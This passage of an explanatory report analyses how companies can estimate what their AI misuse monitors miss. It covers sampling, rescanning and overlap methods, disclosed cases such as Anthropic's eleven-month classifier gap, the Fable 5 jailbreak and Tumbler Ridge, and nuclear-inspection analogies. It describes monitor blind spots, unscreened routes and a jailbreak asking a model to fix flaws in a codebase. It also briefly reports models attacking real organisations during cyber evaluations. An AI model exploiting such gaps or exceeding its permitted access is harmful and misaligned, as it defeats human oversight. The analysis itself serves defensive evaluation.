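On the bell curves used earlier to illustrate thresholds, about 80% of the misses lie in the 0.9% of traffic nearest the threshold. Suppose the company divides unflagged traffic into three bands by score and samples them at different rates:

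| Score | Exchanges per day | Misses per day | Share sampled | Sampled per day | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 90,000 | 0.80 | 50% | 45,000 | 2 |
| Lower | 900,000 | 0.19 | 5% | 45,000 | 20 |
| Lowest | 9 million | 0.01 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 1,000 |

This method is called stratified sampling, and the weights in the last column correct for the uneven sampling rates. Reviewers read half of the top band, so each miss they find there counts as two, while each miss in the lowest band counts as a thousand. Over 30 days, reviewers would find about 12 misses in the top band. Doubling that and dividing by 30 gives the correct figure of 0.8 a day. A plain random sample of the same size, about 3 million exchanges, would most likely find none.

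The improvement depends on the monitor giving its misses fairly high scores. A good jailbreak may make a harmful request look ordinary, which puts the exchange in the lowest band, where reviewers read one in a thousand. Even if reviewers find no misses for a month, that band could still contain up to 100 a day, ten times the bound from a plain random sample of the same size.

Suppose a jailbreak puts 50 harmful exchanges a day into the lowest band. Over the month, the plain sample would include about 15 of them, while the stratified sample would include one or two and have a 22% chance of including none. A company that stratifies by score therefore learns a lot about misuse its monitor almost flagged, but less about misuse the monitor scores as harmless, which is usually the greater danger. It should still draw a large part of its sample from the lowest scores.

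Labelling errors also matter most in the lowest band. If a reviewer wrongly marks one harmless exchange there as harmful, the monthly total rises by a thousand misses, or about 33 a day.

The company can also sample by topic. If 1% of traffic concerns biology, anyone seeking help with a biological weapon should be somewhere in those 100,000 daily exchanges. Bounding misses there at 10 a day takes 30,000 clean samples, a hundredth of the number needed across all traffic. The bound covers only exchanges correctly identified as biology, and someone who disguises a request's subject is more likely than an honest user to be left out.

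### Rescanning old traffic

A company can run a stronger model over everything the original monitor let through, instead of sampling. The stronger model can run more slowly, read an account's whole history and look for jailbreaks that nobody knew about when the messages arrived. Anthropic did this with the contractors' chats its classifiers had failed to screen.

In a month of the running example, 300 of 300 million exchanges are harmful, and the monitor misses 30 of them. If the stronger model catches 80% of those misses and wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 100,000, it returns 24 real misses and about 3,000 false alarms. One person could read all of these in about three weeks. The company then divides 24 by 0.8 and correctly estimates 30 misses.

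The 80% is the weak point because it has to be the stronger model's detection rate on cases the first monitor missed, and a company will usually know only the model's rate on a test set. The missed cases are harder than average, and the two models may find the same ones hard. If the stronger model catches only 20% of 30 misses, it returns 6. A company that still divides by 0.8 will conclude that there were seven or eight misses and that its monitor has a 97% detection rate.

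A newer model from the same company, trained on similar examples under similar rules, could easily miss the same misuse as its predecessor. Karne's experiments, in which different monitors tended to miss the same requests, suggest that this is a realistic worry. A rescan with the newer model can give the company a minimum count of misses, but the company needs other evidence to say that there were no more.

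Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the count. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 3,000 false alarms, they add 30 imaginary misses to the 24 real ones.

A company can rescan only the conversations it has kept, and some customers pay for services that keep very little. Rescanning everything with a large model is also expensive. Rescanning a random tenth of the traffic would cut the cost by 90%, but in the example it would find only two or three misses.

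### Comparing two monitors

If two monitors run on the same traffic, the company can use the overlap in the misuse they flag to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release a first catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose monitor A catches 270 of the month's harmful exchanges. Monitor B catches 240, and 216 of them are among A's:

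| | B flags | B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 216 | 54 |
| A doesn't flag | 24 | Unknown |

Monitor B caught 216 of the 270 cases that monitor A caught, or 80%. If the monitors are independent, B should also have caught 80% of the cases that A missed. B caught 24 of those, so A must have missed 30, and 6 of them escaped both monitors. In general, the estimated total is A's catches multiplied by B's catches, divided by the number of cases both caught. Here that is 270 × 240 ÷ 216, or 300.

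The method is attractive for rare misuse because no reviewer has to search the unflagged traffic. But the company can't check the assumption of independence from the table. Suppose another 300 harmful exchanges that month all used a jailbreak that neither monitor can detect. The table would be the same, so the company would still estimate a total of 300 harmful exchanges and a 90% detection rate for A, when A's real rate was 45%.

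The estimate is also too low when both monitors have trouble with the same kind of exchange, even if they catch some of them. Suppose 200 of the month's 300 harmful exchanges are plain requests, which each monitor catches 90% of the time, and 100 are disguised, which each catches 30% of the time. Each monitor then catches 210 exchanges, 171 of which the other also catches. The formula gives a total of 258 instead of 300, so each monitor appears to have a detection rate of 81% when its true rate is 70%.

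If the company can tell plain requests from disguised ones, it can correct this error by estimating the total for each kind separately. Each monitor catches 180 plain requests, including 162 that both catch, which gives the correct total of 200. Each catches 30 disguised requests, including 9 that both catch, which gives a total of 100. The company can't make a separate estimate for a disguise it has never seen.

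The method works best when the monitors use different evidence. One could read conversations while the other looks only at payment details and login patterns. Two language models reading the same text are a poor pair, even if the models are different.

Reviewers have to decide which flagged exchanges are harmful before anyone can fill in the table, and their errors can raise or lower the estimate. If they wrongly judge 20 harmless exchanges from each monitor to be harmful, and the two sets don't overlap, the estimated total rises from 300 to 349. If they fail to recognise a whole kind of misuse, it will be missing from both the table and the estimate.

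### Tracing back from known cases

Once investigators confirm a case of misuse, they can search the account's history and count the harmful exchanges that the monitor didn't flag. They can also look for other accounts that share its infrastructure or habits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, gives several examples. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced false news had rotated through 29 accounts. In a case from China, investigators found a second group of accounts through infrastructure it shared with the first.

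Tracing back through known cases of misuse is an efficient way to find misses, because the search starts where misuse is common. But the cases a company knows about are the ones its monitor was best at catching. Suppose 100 people each make five harmful requests, and the monitor flags each request independently 10% of the time. It would flag about 41 people at least once. If the company traces back only through those 41 accounts, it finds that the monitor flagged 50 of their 205 requests, or 24%. The true rate is 10%, but the company's calculation leaves out the 59 people who were never flagged.

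The company can avoid this bias by starting from cases that outsiders reported, since its monitor had no part in selecting them. It can then check what share of those cases its own systems had already flagged. But outsiders also miss some kinds of misuse. Journalists and researchers notice propaganda after somebody publishes it, but they have little chance of noticing a person who quietly asks for help with a pathogen.

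Nine of the cases in Anthropic's report are influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public debate. Two began with an outside tip, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes the other seven to its own detection or investigations. The report can't include operations that nobody noticed, so these counts don't show what share of influence operations Anthropic catches. Two tips are also far too few to estimate what its systems missed.

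Investigators also have to label the traced exchanges carefully. A Kenyan account that produced fake grassroots political posts used the same workflow to advertise shops. If Anthropic counted everything on such an account as harmful, it would record ordinary marketing as misses.

### How long disclosed cases ran

Threat intelligence reports rarely give the date of the first harmful exchange, the first flag and the ban together. They do contain enough detail to show that some misuse continued for weeks or longer:

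| Operation in Anthropic's report | Evidence of how long it used Claude |
|---|---|
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations |
| A lone hacktivist attacking European political groups | Ran for a month on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A network of about 70 false news sites | Probably at least 11 weeks |
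| False news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15, or about 100 batches |
| A commercial surveillance platform in the Persian Gulf | Still at the pilot stage when Anthropic banned the account |

The 11-week figure is inferred from two dates. The false news sites were already publishing coordinated articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, in the sense that few real people had read the articles, but an account can be misused for a long time before a propaganda campaign finds readers. This network had published at least 8,913 articles by the time it was stopped.

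Whether three weeks is a long time depends on the harm. In one intrusion, the suspected ShinyHunters members started with a single stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Stopping them after three weeks would have been too late for that victim and many others. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended his use of Claude, but the platform was already running on local models.

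A long delay doesn't necessarily mean the monitor missed many exchanges. It may have flagged the first one, and then the company may have needed weeks to review it, or investigators may have kept watching to identify everyone involved. Stolen keys add another difficulty because the activity appears under an honest customer's name. Anthropic does acknowledge one clear lapse, in one of three linked cases of Chinese state surveillance, where Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

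OpenAI's most recent report of this kind, from 8 October 2026, has even less information about timing. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes an Iranian operation whose operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and pitch them to real news outlets under invented names. Nearly 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Their publication dates don't establish when the operators began using ChatGPT, but if they used it from the start, OpenAI took about 15 months to stop them. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts the operation used.

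The age of an operation can be just as misleading. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a fake Israeli think tank. The think tank's website dated from February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. But the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site, and they could have started using ChatGPT much later.

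### Why disclosed cases can't give a rate

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That would be a detection rate of about 80% if 50 such networks had used its models, or about 1% if 4,000 had. The reports contain no estimate of the total, so readers can't calculate the actual rate. A rise in the number of disclosed cases could result from more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

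The published cases aren't a random sample even of the misuse that companies find. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical ones.

Some people who misuse AI are much easier to catch than others. The Russian operators in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for their superiors. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. Operators who did this writing themselves would have left OpenAI with less evidence. The write-ups were also unreliable, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

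The average delay in these reports is probably shorter than the true average, because the reports leave out every operation that is still running unnoticed. Suppose 100 operations start on the same day, and a company finds 20 of them after three weeks and never finds the rest. Its report would list 20 cases with a delay of three weeks. A company that faced only 20 operations and found them all after three weeks would publish the same report.

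A count of zero is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and points to the safeguards that make them less useful for such work. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or Anthropic may have missed some of them. To put an upper bound on the malicious activity it missed, Anthropic would have to report how many unflagged exchanges it sampled at random from those models and how often its reviewers recognise an attack when they read one.

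## When does a lapse count as a serious failure?

A company that searches thoroughly for misses will find some, and most will be within the rate its monitor was designed to allow. The monitor in the running example misses an average of about one harmful exchange a day. If a rescan finds one or two misses from a single day, the monitor is probably working as planned. If it finds five, the company should look for a cause, such as a new jailbreak or a broken classifier. If misses are independent, a monitor with that average will miss five or more exchanges on only about one day in 270.

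A programme failure is a fault in the design or running of the whole screening system, and it can occur without a single miss, for example when somebody switches off a classifier. A useful test is whether the company counted the lapse when it decided that its risk was acceptable. In the earlier example, 100 people a year attempt some serious harm and the company has to stop 90, so ten get through by design. Suppose an error leaves 1% of traffic unscreened. If misuse is as common there as elsewhere, the number who get through rises from 10 to 10.9, which hardly matters. If half of the 100 people learn about the unscreened route and use it, the number rises to 55, which is 45 more than the company counted, and expected harm rises from 50 units a year to 275.

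### Signs of a fault

The seriousness of a lapse depends partly on how long it lasted compared with how long the harm takes. If a biology classifier fails for an afternoon, a novice who needs dozens of answers over several weeks gains very little, but someone who needs only one answer has enough time to get it. If the classifier fails for a year, the novice also has enough time.

The seriousness of a lapse depends more on who sent the unscreened traffic and what the model could do for them than on the amount of traffic. If the model can help an attacker no more than a search engine can, the lapse adds little risk.

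Logs largely determine what the company can do afterwards. Without a record of what the monitor flagged, staff have to go back to the raw transcripts, which the company may have deleted.

Other signs help show whether more faults are likely. A second lapse with the same cause means that the first repair didn't work, and several lapses with different causes in one part of the system suggest that nobody was responsible for that part. A company has more reason to expect its own checks to find the next fault if they found this one than if an outsider or an accident revealed it. A good repair removes the cause as well as the fault, and prompt disclosure lets other developers check their own systems for the same problem. Regulators have their own legal tests, but a company can look for these signs in any lapse, including one that breaks no law.

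### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the best-documented programme failure so far. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. The gap began in the month Anthropic first released models with these classifiers. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access to the unscreened platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

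A setting meant only for internal use caused the lapse and also switched off the logging of flags. Anthropic had planned to let some users reach models without these classifiers, and its summary of its May 2025 safeguards mentions them. But those exemptions are for people the company has decided to trust, and it had made no such decision about the contractors.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

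When Anthropic later rescanned the chats with Claude Sonnet 5, the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source | Transcripts marked high risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen ones from the red-teaming group. They found a handful of conversations that could have been used for good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

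That conclusion is plausible, since few people want to build a biological weapon and fewer would look for a data-labelling job to do it. But the evidence for it has two weaknesses. The first is that short conversations don't rule out a long project, because somebody who needed dozens of answers could have collected them over many conversations. If 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges, the average contractor had about 2,700.

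The other weakness is that staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, although Anthropic itself named red-teaming as the job an attacker would have wanted. Even if all 30 were innocent, up to about 34 of the 378 could have come from someone with bad intentions, at 95% confidence. Reading the rest might not have shown whether any did, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous help, and an attacker's transcripts would have looked like good work.

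Despite the clean result, Anthropic has changed its February 2026 risk rating from "very low" to "low". It had published that rating in its first Risk Report, while the gap was still open, and had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the security side of the August report, places this change in the category for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it is concerned because the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

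thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right thing to worry about. He is troubled less by the original mistake than by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone told him that they had got round Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running, rather than a jailbreak. That matters for how a company spends its effort, because thousands of hours of red-teaming against a classifier can't reveal a platform where nobody turned it on.

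A second lapse on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used the key for work nobody had assigned them. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

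### The Fable 5 suspension

The contractors' gap affected a large amount of traffic for most of a year, and the public learned about it four months after it ended. In June 2026, a much smaller lapse took a model away from all its users within days of its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) supply most of the dates:

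| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern time | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, about 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
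| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

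The two sides describe the hours before the letter differently. A government official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic described a sudden demand over an unspecified "national security threat". Both accounts could be true if officials talked for hours without explaining what they had found. Amazon, whose researchers had found the way round the safeguards, would not discuss its conversations with the government.

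Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It says a demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and did not think it justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

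Anthropic added in its 30 June account that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which made the finding sound somewhat more serious. But Anthropic had by then tested other models and found that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

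Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026) confirms in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored access worldwide. Jacobs describes the outcome in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* as an agreement between the company and the administration.

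The 99% figure is weak evidence that the safeguards as a whole improved, because it covers only the technique Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise. Even with that technique, a person who could retry freely would have about a 50% chance of getting through within 69 attempts, if exactly 99% failed and each attempt was independent. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model's answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

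The Amazon technique looks like an expected miss when judged against what Anthropic had allowed for in advance. Anthropic had said at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would get through. Its cyber classifiers, like its biology filters, also had a safety margin, and in its view the technique got into this margin but didn't reach anything dangerous. Outsiders can't fully check that view, because the letter gave no details of the government's concern and most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic. The government may have known something it did not put in writing.

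The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find or obtain it

Anthropic published no scores for the Amazon technique. Going by Anthropic's account, the technique would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. But a request to read some code and fix the flaws takes little skill and isn't hard to think of, so it could score high on the other two. The overall severity would then depend on how the scale combines the scores, and Anthropic's June proposal had no rule for this. The technique would be minor if a low score on one criterion can cancel a high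 score on another, but serious if the highest score sets the overall severity.

The scale would be of little use for judging the contractors' gap, because it measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, and nobody needed a jailbreak to use the human feedback platforms. It also leaves out how long a gap stayed open and whether the company could have noticed anyone using it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

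A company can fail to prevent harm even when its monitor correctly detects misuse. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and five children and a teacher at a secondary school, according to the German broadcaster DW. Canadian police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

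OpenAI's systems had flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had banned it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. That threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the site Seek Your Sounds.

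The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The British Columbia government says OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting already planned by both sides, and did not mention its concerns about the attacker. The day after that meeting, OpenAI asked the province how to reach the RCMP.

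On 26 February, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker had evaded the ban with a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found this account only after police published her name. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), OpenAI also said that it had changed its rules and would have reported the messages to the police under the new ones.

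Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account.

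The June flag would count as a success in a table of detection rates. The lapse came afterwards and had two separate parts: the decision not to call the police and the failure to enforce the ban.

The decision not to call the police followed a rule, and the fair way to judge a rule is by all the cases it covers. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners will go on to attack someone. (These numbers are invented.) Two possible rules might work like this:

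| Rule | Accounts reported to police | Future attackers among them | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, for imminent threats only | 500 | 6 | 83 |
| Looser | 2,000 | 9 | 222 |

The looser rule would alert the police to three more attackers, but it would also produce 1,497 more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it said it avoids over-enforcement because that can distress people, for example when police turn up. Some attackers will go unreported under either rule, so one terrible case isn't enough by itself to conclude that the rule was wrong.

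Still, the argument for OpenAI's old rule is weaker than it looks. The harm from three missed attackers could easily outweigh the harm from 1,500 unnecessary reports, and the police can often judge a threat better than a company can because they may already know the person. Requiring a threat to be "imminent" also excludes people who plan for months, as this attacker may have done. OpenAI changed the rule quickly, which suggests it could have adopted a looser one earlier. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack in February.

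OpenAI's failure to catch the second account is harder to defend, because the company had already decided that this person should not use ChatGPT. It had systems to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and she evaded them without its knowledge. As with the novice who loses an account and replaces it in ten minutes, the ban could work only if the check on new accounts did. This is a fault in how the programme was run, whatever she used the second account for.

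The case also shows a limit of the uplift model. If ChatGPT gave the attacker no practical help, her use of it added nothing to the expected harm that the model measures. But OpenAI still held information about a violent person, and the survivors blame the company for how it handled that information.

### The three cases side by side

| | Anthropic's contractor chats | Fable 5 bypass | Tumbler Ridge account |
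|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven months | Three days from release to suspension | About eight months from ban to attack |
| Extent | About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges | One reported technique on a public model | One person with two accounts |
| What was exposed | Possible help with biological weapons | Finding software flaws, which weaker models could also do | Warning signs of violence |
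| Records | No flags recorded, but Anthropic had transcripts to search | 30 days of customer data kept | First account flagged and reviewed, second not linked to it |
| Recurrence | Another lapse on the same platforms | Other jailbreaks, all minor according to Anthropic | Ban evaded at least once |
| Who found it | Finder not named in press accounts | Amazon researchers | OpenAI found the first account, but the second only after police named the attacker |
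| Repair | Old messages rescanned and February rating revised | New classifier within three weeks | Referral rule changed |

The contractors' gap is the clearest programme failure of the three, although Anthropic found no harm from it. Almost every sign indicates a failure, and the missing log entries are the most serious because they prevented the company's other safeguards from making up for the missing classifiers. The Fable 5 bypass is the closest to an expected miss, but that judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's own tests and would change if somebody showed that the technique enabled attacks that weaker models can't carry out. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the evaded ban was a programme failure, while the referral rule was a design choice that OpenAI has since abandoned.

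The consequences did not follow this order. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the bypass took it offline for 19. A company looking at these two Anthropic cases might conclude that it should worry most about what a competitor can demonstrate to the government, and less about a flaw that no outsider can see.

### Whether a lapse without harm is a failure

People who work in security often hold that a gap in a critical control is a failure even if nobody exploited it. rud.is applies this view to the contractors' chats, arguing that an eleven-month gap that also stopped its own logging can't be minor, whatever the outcome. The opposite view is that a lapse matters only if it caused harm or probably would have. Anthropic's statement of 12 June is closer to this view, as it opposed the recall partly because nobody had shown the company a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful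 result.

When the harm is rare, outcomes are a poor guide to how serious a lapse was. If a gap in monitoring raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, people who judged the company only by what happened would still excuse it 99 years out of 100.

Judging a lapse by the harm it caused also rewards companies for not investigating. A less candid company than Anthropic could have skipped the rescan and truthfully said that it knew of no harm. Keeping poor logs would improve a company's record too, because they make harm harder to prove.

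If every gap counts as a serious failure, the label no longer separates serious lapses from minor ones. Large systems always have some traffic that takes an unexpected route. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Anthropic argued in June that a recall for every narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. The company has an interest in saying so, but the institute's results support its argument.

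Harsh public criticism of a company that discloses harmless gaps could also discourage it and its rivals from disclosing more. Anthropic chose to reveal much of what is in its August report, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The report somewhat improved thezvi's opinion of the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them.

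These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because whether a programme failed and how severely to respond are separate questions. A programme has failed if a critical control was not running where the company believed it was, even if no harm resulted. The response should depend on the harm that was likely at the time, given what the gap exposed and who could reach it. By this standard, the contractors' gap was a failure that called for a search of every other platform, but not for withdrawing a model in August over a gap that had closed in April. The Fable 5 bypass called for a better classifier, and a recall would have required evidence that the technique did more than Anthropic's tests suggest.

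Anthropic's conduct fits this division fairly well. In June it rejected the recall, and in August it raised its estimate of a past risk because of a gap that had apparently caused no harm.

### What a clean search can excuse

How much a clean search should reassure people depends on how likely it was to find any misuse that had happened. Suppose that before the search, there was a 10% chance that at least one contractor had misused the access. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the search would have found such misuse 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would have found it 20% of the time.

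A search can also fail because it leaves out the transcripts that matter. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during cyber evaluations. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the missing set only in August, while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These incidents involved the behaviour of models rather than misuse by people, but a company looking for misuse can make the same mistake.

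In the contractors' case, Anthropic knew which platforms the setting had affected, so it had a better idea of where to look. Its clean result is reasonable evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a biological weapon in an ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence about people who disguised their requests, and weaker still about anyone with a red-teaming job.

Even a perfect search would cover only the gap the company had already found. After the evaluation incidents, Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether it would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence. A company might be able to promise that for one faulty setting, but not for faults that nobody has discovered. It can reduce the risk from those mainly by finding them sooner.

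Finding serious monitoring gaps sooner can greatly reduce the number open at any time. Suppose a company accidentally creates one such gap a year and takes eleven months to find each. On average, 0.9 gaps are open at any time, so on a typical day the company probably has one it doesn't know about. If it found each gap within a week, the average would fall to 0.02, even if its staff made just as many mistakes. The company or an outside auditor could run daily test cases on every platform, which could reveal a switched-off classifier in less than a week.

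## What tests do regulators apply to screening programmes?

Regulators in other fields have judged imperfect screening for decades. Nuclear inspectors decide in advance how likely they should be to detect missing material. US bank regulators accept that some criminal money will get past a bank, and check whether the bank designed its screening sensibly and ran it as designed. The new laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. A misuse monitor could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

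### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists the values it uses. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The "conversion time" is how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

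| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, so they err on the side of caution. The faster a country could use a material, the sooner inspectors have to notice that it is missing. They check each facility thoroughly enough to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, and often enough to catch a sudden diversion in time.

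They also choose a probability of detection. The common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which the IAEA calls low, medium and high. This formula gives the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

*N* is the number of items in the store, *D* is the fewest items somebody would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Somebody would have to empty at least ten of them to get 8 kg:

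| Chosen probability of detection | Containers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 90% | 103 |

The high level takes almost nine times as much checking as the low one. Repeated inspections can raise the overall chance of detection at the low level. Twelve monthly inspections, each with a 20% chance of finding the diversion, would together have a 93% chance of finding it within a year, if each inspection checks a new random selection of containers and the emptied containers stay empty.

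A careful thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. Inspectors would need to pick only 12 containers for a 90% chance of including at least one that was short, but they would have to notice that 10% was missing. The IAEA treats the chance of selecting a bad item and the chance of recognising it as separate, and warns that the real chance of detection can be lower than the chosen level. People who split a harmful project into small requests create the same problem for a misuse monitor, which has more chances to catch them, but each request is harder to recognise as harmful.

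The IAEA also fixes a false-alarm probability before it analyses its data, generally at a small value such as 1%. That rate is workable because the IAEA runs far fewer tests than an AI company does. At 1%, the monitor in the running example would raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

### A nuclear-style goal for AI

A regulator who copied this approach would have to specify an amount of help, a time limit and a probability. For example, a hypothetical rule for biological weapons might require a 90% chance of detecting, within two weeks of the first answer, anyone who gets 20 substantial answers.

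Such a rule has several advantages. It counts people rather than messages, so a company could meet it with a monitor that catches only 11% of requests, if the catches are independent. Offline review would count if it happened within the two weeks. Someone who spread a project over five accounts would still count as one person, so the company would have to get better at linking accounts. The rule would also expose a monitor that a universal jailbreak defeats every time.

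Choosing the unit is the hard part. Kilograms of plutonium of the same grade are about equally useful, and each can be used in only one bomb. Twenty answers from an AI system might cover a whole project or explain one step 20 times, and the person who gets them can pass them to a hundred others. Experts would have to agree on which answers count, then revise the list as public knowledge and the models changed. They might need a different list for each kind of cyberattack target.

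Misuse of an AI model also removes nothing that an inspector could later find missing. When a country declares its stock, inspectors compare the containers with the declaration, so an empty container remains as evidence until somebody refills it. When a model answers a harmful question, the transcript is often the company's only evidence. If the company deletes transcripts after 30 days and reviews them once a quarter, about two-thirds of the quarter's transcripts are deleted before the review.

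Nuclear inspectors have had coverage gaps too. A 90% chance of detection at declared facilities does not cover facilities that a country never declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities came to light in some countries, the IAEA began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole. An AI regulator would similarly have to ask for a list of every product and platform through which people can reach a model, and then check that the list was complete.

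### Isolated violations at banks

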